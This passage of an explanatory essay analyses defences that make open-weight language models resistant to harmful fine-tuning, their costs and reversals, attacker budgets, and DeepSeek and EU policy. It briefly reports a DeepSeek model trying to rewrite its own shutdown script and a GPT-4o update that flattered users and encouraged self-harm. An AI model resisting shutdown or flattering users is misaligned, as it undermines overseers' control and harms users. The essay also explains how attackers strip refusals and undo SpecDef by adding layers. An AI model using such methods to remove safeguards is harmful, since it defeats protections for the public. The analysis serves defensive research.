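| BECON | 1% | 3% | 27% | 50% | 53% |

Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. At 20 passes, RepNoise did better than BECON, but all three ended up with similar results. Running twenty times as many passes raises the cost from a few cents to less than a few dollars. BECON also had drawbacks for honest users. The model's score on a school science test fell from 76% to 72%, and it learned mathematics slightly less well, although it learned to classify news articles better.

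*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes an attempt to block the gradients that fine-tuning uses to update a model's weights. Many language models contain gates, small functions that control how much of a signal passes through. The gradient for the weights that feed a gate is proportional to the gate's slope. When the gate's input is strongly negative, the slope is almost zero, so those weights hardly change. The developer trains a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material to see which gates respond, then lowers the inputs to those gates in the original model.

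They tested this by teaching models facts about invented authors that the models had never seen. The scores show how much an attacker could get the model to reproduce while it kept at least 90% of its usefulness:

| Model | No defence | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.1% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.1% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.5% | 98.4% |

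The very strong result for the 3B model probably comes more from the 90% cutoff than from slower learning. Halfway through the attack, the defended model reproduced 19.9% of the material and the undefended one 19.4%. The cutoff excludes versions of the model that the attack has damaged, so a small change in usefulness can sharply raise or lower the final score. The seal is also far from complete, since in a 2-billion-parameter model it reduced the average slope of the selected gates by only about a quarter on forbidden text and by 11% on harmless text.

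### SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues took the most direct route and raised the curvature for all training. Their method, spectral deformation or SpecDef, acts on singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches the numbers it multiplies. They show that a model's largest curvature can't be lower than a product that includes the largest singular value of one of its weight matrices:

largest curvature ≥ a × σ₁(W) × c × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

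Here σ₁(W) is that singular value, and a and c depend on the data and the rest of the network. The angles measure how well the directions of W line up with those of its neighbours. If they line up badly, a cosine may be close to zero and the formula guarantees very little. SpecDef therefore enlarges several singular values in several layers.

Enlarging a matrix would normally ruin the model, so SpecDef adds a second matrix that cancels the change. As in Bakman and colleagues' fragile models, the outputs stay the same but each training step has a much larger effect. With SpecDef, the effect is so large that ordinary training steps destroy the model.

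The defender chooses a multiplier, α, for the singular values. In the main experiments, Rosati and colleagues applied it to the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers. Even when α was a billion, no score on a set of ability tests changed by more than one percentage point. Changing ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

With α at 10,000, every attempt to restore biology knowledge to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made it collapse, at all five learning rates. A model counted as collapsed when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. Refusals were harder to protect. Some attempts to remove them may have succeeded at 10,000, and α had to reach a million before every run collapsed. Three optimizers that account for curvature, which might have done better, also failed once α was high enough.

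An attacker could avoid a collapse by taking much smaller steps, but computers store each weight with limited precision, so very small adjustments have no useful effect. SpecDef is designed to leave no learning rate that is both small enough to keep training stable and large enough to change the model.

A low α can make a model easier to attack than no defense at all. With α at 1,000, attacks on gpt-oss-20b took an average of 16 steps instead of 580, although some of those runs collapsed. The optimizer was still stable often enough for the larger gradients to speed up the attacks.

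SpecDef's biggest practical problem is that it also blocks harmless training. It stops someone who wants to fine-tune the model to summarize contracts better, just as it stops an attacker. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might tie the high curvature to particular kinds of data, but that would run into the limit Zheng and colleagues found when harmful and harmless data are similar.

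### What it costs to undo

Rosati and colleagues don't present SpecDef as secure. Someone who recognizes the change it makes to the weights can reverse it directly. The researchers had also found a more general weakness, which two theorems describe, so they didn't try to hide the change.

By Theorem 7, a defender can raise curvature without limit, while leaving the outputs unchanged, only through the weight matrices. The rest of the network can contribute only a limited amount. This assumes that the data has a maximum size and that the functions between layers don't amplify their inputs much. These assumptions hold for most current models, though very unusual designs might be exceptions.

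Theorem 8 limits what the defender gains. Let n be the number of layers and M the largest singular value in the defended model. For any whole number k, an attacker who knows about the defence can reduce that value to

M^(1/k), using at most (k − 1) × n additional layers

without changing the model's outputs. If M is a million, a k of 2 brings it down to 1,000, a k of 3 to 100 and a k of 6 to 10. The extra cost rises in proportion to k and to the size of the model. A defender who squares M, from a million to a trillion, only forces the attacker to double k.

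Rosati and colleagues first checked this on a Llama model with one altered layer. The model became trainable again with one extra layer when α was 100,000, two when it was a million and three when it was a billion. With one layer fewer, it stayed untrainable. If M is roughly equal to α, the extra layers reduced M to between 100 and about 320 in the successful cases, and to about 1,000 in the closest failures. So the model could still be trained with a singular value of a few hundred in the altered layer.

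They then altered every layer of SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters. Before the defence, its refusals disappeared within ten steps. SpecDef itself enlarged the model to 876 million parameters, and recovery required a still larger one:

| α | Parameters needed, compared with the defended model |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1 million | about 6 times |
| 10 million | about 10 times |

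The factor of ten may overstate the growth of the whole model, perhaps because it counts only the layers that the attack affects. Rosati and colleagues give the total for the last row as 4.99 billion parameters, which is 5.7 times 876 million. Memory use also rose 5.7-fold, from 1.63 to 9.30 GB, and the time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

The effort the attack required in this test grew faster than the theorem might suggest. If it had grown in proportion to the logarithm of α, it would have risen from 4 to about 5.6 as α went from 100,000 to 10 million. Rosati and colleagues explain that moderate singular values in many layers multiply together, so the attacker has to reduce each of them further. Theorem 8 guarantees only smaller singular values and gives no threshold below which training works again. Three results from one very small model can't establish how the effort would grow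 in a large one.

### What the theorems leave open

The paper's theorems apply only to defences that work by raising the largest curvature, though its conclusion describes all defences that rely solely on the dynamics of training as inherently limited. Rosati and colleagues' measurements show that earlier methods don't raise the largest curvature. Models protected by RepNoise, TAR and similar methods had about the same singular values as an ordinary Llama model.

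Those methods seem to work by flattening the loss landscape in the directions that matter for harmful training, so an attacker using a low learning rate barely changes the weights. This flatness was fragile. Seven defended models had stayed below 60% on the biology test for 510 fine-tuning steps. After a slight increase in curvature that left their outputs the same, six passed 60% in an average of 23 to 196 steps. The seventh, TAR, reached 51% on average, and at least one of its runs collapsed.

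Theorem 8 therefore doesn't rule out BECON or gradient sealing, but both depend on flatness too, so there is reason to doubt they would hold up better. A defence might also combine flat and steep directions. In Rosati and colleagues' experiments, SpecDef worked at lower settings on a model that already had TAR, though SpecDef initially made RepNoise easier to break.

Other approaches don't depend on the speed of training. Rosati and colleagues name hardware attestation, in which a chip proves that it is running approved software; functional encryption, which lets someone compute a chosen result without seeing the underlying data; and compiling a model into a form that is hard to modify. These could in principle stop any attacker who can't afford to train a new model. But they may also prevent honest users from inspecting or adapting the model, and they wouldn't stop someone from training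 a new model on the protected model's answers.

### Does a factor of ten matter?

Removing the refusals from Llama 3 70B cost less than $2.50. Suppose SpecDef enlarged that model in the same proportion as it did SmolLM2, and that recovery then required the full tenfold increase in parameters. The attacker would be training a model about 24 times the original size. The GPU time would cost about $60, and the reversal cost ratio would rise from 12 in 100 million to about 300 in 100 million.

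Memory would be a bigger obstacle than cost. At 16 bits per weight, the enlarged model would need more than forty 80 GB GPUs instead of two. They would rent for about $140 an hour, and few individuals could run them together. A defence like this could stop many people from removing refusals themselves, but not from downloading a version someone else had already modified.

Honest users of the defended model would need more than twice as much memory to run it and could not fine-tune it. These drawbacks would last for as long as they used the model, while an attacker would have to do the extra work only once.

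A defence would have to multiply the cost of removal by more than 800,000 to bring the ratio for Llama 3 70B up to one tenth. In the SmolLM2 test, making SpecDef a hundred times stronger multiplied the attacker's cost by 2.5.

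## What would strong embedded alignment achieve if it existed?

Strong embedded alignment would stop attackers who can't afford to train a new model, unless they had a cheaper way to get what they wanted. If the model had been publicly released, they usually would. It would do more to protect a stolen model that is well ahead of anything the public can download. It would also make a model's flaws expensive to correct.

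### The attacker's alternatives

Someone who wants help with a harmful task rarely needs one particular model. They can:

- remove the refusals from the protected model
- fine-tune its base model, if the developer has published that too
- download a copy that someone else has already altered
- use another model with weaker safeguards
- train a new model, perhaps by distilling an existing one

A sensible attacker picks the cheapest route, so making one route more expensive helps only until another becomes cheaper. Suppose, with invented prices, that nobody has yet shared an altered copy of a model, that removing its refusals costs $300, and that turning its base model into an assistant that never refuses costs $1,000. A rival model has weak safeguards but is slightly less capable, and the attacker would pay $5,000 to avoid that drawback. Distillation costs $500,000, and training a new model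 from scratch costs $20 million.

| What developers do | Cheapest route left | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Remove the refusals | $300 |
| Make removal cost $20 million | Fine-tune the base model | $1,000 |
| Also withhold the base model | Use the rival model | $5,000 |
| Also protect every rival model equally well | Distil a new model | $500,000 |
| Also prevent distillation | Remove the refusals or train from scratch | $20 million |

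In the second row, the developer has made removal about 67,000 times as expensive, but the attacker's cost has only roughly tripled. The developer can reach the third row alone. The fourth needs the cooperation of every company that releases a comparable model, in every country. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. China's government encourages open releases while insisting on security and control, and it has not decided how to balance the two, according to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

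Even the protection in the last row can fail if one person pays the $20 million and shares the modified model, because others can then use it without paying that amount. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Distillation is a less complete way to get around strong embedded alignment than the table suggests. A new model trained on a protected model's answers can learn its general abilities, but those answers leave out whatever the protected model refuses to explain, so the attacker would have to find that material elsewhere.

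If a protected model is hard to adapt, many honest users will also choose a rival. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that restricting access to open models would push demand towards less transparent and less governed ones. A company that achieved strong alignment but made harmless fine-tuning harder could therefore lose most of its users to companies that hadn't tried to achieve strong alignment.

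### How long the barrier would last

The price of a new model sets the ceiling on the attacker's cost, and that price tends to fall as training methods and chips improve. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year, then after t years

cost of an equally capable model = original cost / 2^t

Assuming that replacement costs halve every year, a $20 million model would cost $2.5 million to replace after three years and $625,000 after five. Rental prices for the H100 rose between late 2025 and early 2026, so any recent saving must have come from better methods or newer chips. Even if the assumed rate is wrong, falling costs matter to anyone who publishes weights, because the weights stay the same while the alternatives improve. A model could have a reversal cost ratio of one at release and still offer little protection five years later.

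Rivals may catch up much sooner than that. Hedlin cites an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. If a company released a strongly aligned version of its best model, attackers might have to wait only months for a less protected one that was about as good at hacking. That delay would still have some value, since defenders could use the time to find and fix security flaws.

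### Released, stolen and hosted models

For released weights, all five routes may be open. A thief who takes a closed company's best model has fewer of them, because nobody has published its base model or an altered copy, and no open-weight model is as capable. Strong alignment would remove much of the reason for stealing it, because using it for something it refuses to do would cost as much as training a new one. It wouldn't protect against a thief who wanted the model for work it never refuses, such as ordinary programming. It would also fail if the thief took the base model too, which is why the LessWrong author wanted every stage of training to be safe. And the groups best able to steal such weights may be governments that can afford to reverse the alignment even at full cost.

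In the hosted case, a company fine-tunes the model for customers on its own servers. The customers never hold the weights, so they can't edit the refusals out directly. The company can screen their data, limit the amount of training, test the finished model and decline to run it. But customers can still override safeguards through a company's fine-tuning service, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

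Modest resistance to harmful fine-tuning is much more useful when a company controls the training than when an attacker has the weights. A defence like BECON only delays the damage, so an attacker with the weights would keep training. A company could stop each customer's training early, as long as it also counted passes through the data across repeated jobs.

### Whom would the barrier stop?

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, sorts attackers by how much money they have, using the costs of real attacks in 2026 dollars:

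| Budget | Example of an attack at this level |
|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | The stabbing of a British member of parliament in 2010 (at most $75) |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | The attempted bombing of German trains in 2006 |
| $50,000 to $1 million | The September 11 attacks (about $900,000) |
| $1 million to $10 million | The Conti group's ransomware campaigns |
| Over $10 million | The sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo (about $69 million) |

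Everyone in the table can afford to remove a model's refusals today. A cost of a few hundred dollars would deter curious users and some people acting alone. A cost of several thousand dollars would take up much of a small group's budget. A cost of a million dollars would exclude most violent plots, judging by an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Zhang reports that nearly all of them cost less than $50,000.

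Those plots predate language models that could have helped plan them, so they are a rough guide to what similar groups would pay now. The figures also cover whole operations, and a group that must buy equipment can spend only part of its budget on a model. Ransomware gangs are harder to deter with a fixed removal cost, because they expect to make money and can treat that cost as an investment.

Skill matters as well as money. Tse and colleagues divide attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers who can run LoRA on one machine, professional teams capable of full fine-tuning, and groups with resources like the original developer's. They consider the interaction between these groups more important than any group alone, because a team can remove the safeguards and share the modified model with people who couldn't do it themselves.

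A barrier can be useful without stopping the richest attacker, as long as it stops the people who would publish an altered copy. Many of the people who share uncensored models today are probably hobbyists, and few of them would spend $50,000 on one. A government that had spent millions would have good reasons to keep the result to itself. A barrier well below the strong level might therefore keep altered copies scarce, at least until a company or a criminal group decided it could profit from supplying them.

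### Why people want models they can change

One objection to the early removal experiments is that Meta never tried to make Llama 2's safety training hard to remove. Meta published the base weights, which had no refusal training, alongside the chat models. It seems to have wanted to give ordinary users a model that behaved well from the start and to let developers change it as they liked. Meta did hold back a 34-billion-parameter version that hadn't met its safety standards, but that is consistent with a concern for how the model would behave as released. On this view, cheap modification is one of the purposes of open release and shouldn't count as a failure.

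Open weights have considerable benefits. Tse and colleagues list adaptation to languages that large companies neglect, use on private data that must stay on site, and security work by defenders who run a model on their own machines. Much of the research on how refusals work also depends on open weights, since researchers can't look for a refusal direction in a model they can only query. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outside researchers do safety research on a model close to the frontier.

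Several large technology companies support this argument. Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open models to open-source software, which developers anywhere could study, modify and improve. Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI were among the signatories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic didn't sign, but in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

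One reply is that a developer could leave a model's tone, language and most of its refusals easy to change, and make only a few dangerous behaviors hard to restore, such as giving detailed help with biological weapons. Few honest users would notice, and the model would nearly meet the optional trainability condition.

Filtering a subject out of pretraining already works somewhat like strong embedded alignment. The approach is hardest to apply where harmful and harmless work overlap. A hospital laboratory may need some of the biology that a developer would most like to remove, and a security team may need a model that can write exploits. These users would need a separate, less restricted copy, which someone could steal.

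### Who may correct the model?

A method that makes good values hard to change would also make bad values hard to change. Developers make mistakes, and at present they can fix them easily. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, as Casper and colleagues recount. OpenAI was able to restore the previous version, which didn't have the flaw, because it hosted the model and still had that version.

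With strong embedded alignment, a developer who found a flaw in a model's values might not be able to fix it by returning to an older version. If the developer had trained those values in from the first step, every saved snapshot might share the flaw. Correcting Llama 3 70B would then cost about as much as its pretraining, or roughly $21.7 million at the recent median GPU rental price. Few people who had downloaded the weights could pay that, so most would depend on the developer to release a replacement.

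The flaw might make the model harder to control. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who found such behaviour in a model would want to train it away quickly.

A recent DeepSeek policy on severe risks defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably guide, modify or shut down a model. Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, reports that the definition includes a model resisting changes to its goals. Strong embedded alignment is different because it is a property of the weights and doesn't require the model to actively resist. But someone who needs to change the model and can't afford to could face a similar result in practice.

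A developer could keep a way to unlock the weights, and Tse and colleagues describe early work on encryption that would allow only authorized changes. That would solve the cost problem, but it would leave one company deciding which values every user's copy may have. Users in other countries may live under different laws, and reasonable people disagree about what a model should refuse. Strong alignment is therefore easier to defend for a short list of dangers that almost everyone wants to prevent than for a model's values as a whole.

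### What developers and researchers propose

Recent proposals for managing open-weight models mostly assume that attackers will remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removal difficult enough. They list this among 16 open technical problems, which also include better filtering, tests that involve tampering, and ways of tracing altered models.

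In a framework from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues say developers should fine-tune a model adversarially before release and judge it by the worst result. They consider a model fit for full release only if the remaining risk is acceptable even for uncensored versions. If the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, they recommend restricted or gradual release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 gradually, first to vetted security partners, then to users of its hosted service, and later as open weights.

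With strong embedded alignment, a developer could count refusals as a lasting safeguard under these rules and might be able to publish a model that it would otherwise have to keep on its own servers. But the developer would need good evidence that fine-tuning could not easily remove the refusals. If that evidence were wrong, the developer could publish a dangerous model that it could never recall.

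Another approach compares each new model with what attackers can already get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difference "marginal risk" (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). DeepSeek's new policy builds this into its approval process. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each kind of risk:

- L1: the model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary safety tests.
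- L2: it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the best hosted ones. DeepSeek then requires further analysis, strict safeguards and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- L3: it matches or beats the best hosted models, and DeepSeek will publish it only if tests show a comfortable safety margin.

A marginal-risk standard takes account of the attacker's alternatives, since a weaker model adds little when a stronger one is free to download. But the standard shifts with each release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up. Ten releases that each raised the total risk by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6.

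DeepSeek also tests models without the filters that protect its hosted service. As Liu and Zhao describe it, this test doesn't remove the refusals in the weights, so it may understate what an attacker could do for a few dollars. The fine-tuning that Tse and colleagues recommend would be a more realistic test.

Licences are a weaker alternative to strong embedded alignment. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. The paper proposes that developers open up their models in stages as evidence of safety accumulates.

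### The European Union's one-third line

European rules include a threshold that closely resembles the reversal cost ratio. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and having a copyright policy. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. The test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks that come with the most advanced models. As an indication, the Commission uses compute:

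compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the compute needed for a given modification grows with the size of the model. The number of parameters cancels out of the reversal cost ratio for the same reason. If compute stands in for cost, the line falls at a ratio of one third, far above any removal budget that researchers have reported:

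| Modification | Share of original compute | Distance below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Removing Llama 3 70B's refusals | 12 in 100 million | about 2.8 million times |
| Trying to restore biology to a filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model | 0.2% | about 150 times |
| Restoring biology to a small model trained on Wikipedia | 4.9% | about 7 times |

For Llama 3 70B, a third of the pretraining compute would cost about $7.2 million at the median rental price. Reversing strong embedded alignment would take more compute than that threshold, while someone who removed the model's refusals for less than $2.50 would be far below it.

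If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission substitutes fixed figures. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. At the prices and speeds assumed earlier, that much compute would cost about $7.8 million and $78,000, respectively.

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet its criterion today and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. But the guidelines call the compute figure indicative and require a case-by-case assessment, so removing all of a powerful model's refusals might count as a significant change in its systemic risk, however little compute it took. However, the guidelines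 aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Compute is a reasonable guide to how much a model's knowledge has changed but a poor guide to changes in its disposition. The threshold spares almost everyone who adapts a model for ordinary purposes from becoming a provider, but it also exempts almost everyone who removes safeguards. The law firm Orrick argues in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that neither the Act nor the guidelines make clear who must ensure that modifications below the threshold comply. Responsibility may implicitly fall on the original developer, who didn't make the change and, if the weights are public, may never learn of it.

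For hosted fine-tuning, the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. The company running the service could therefore be responsible, and it is also best placed to screen the data and test the resulting model.
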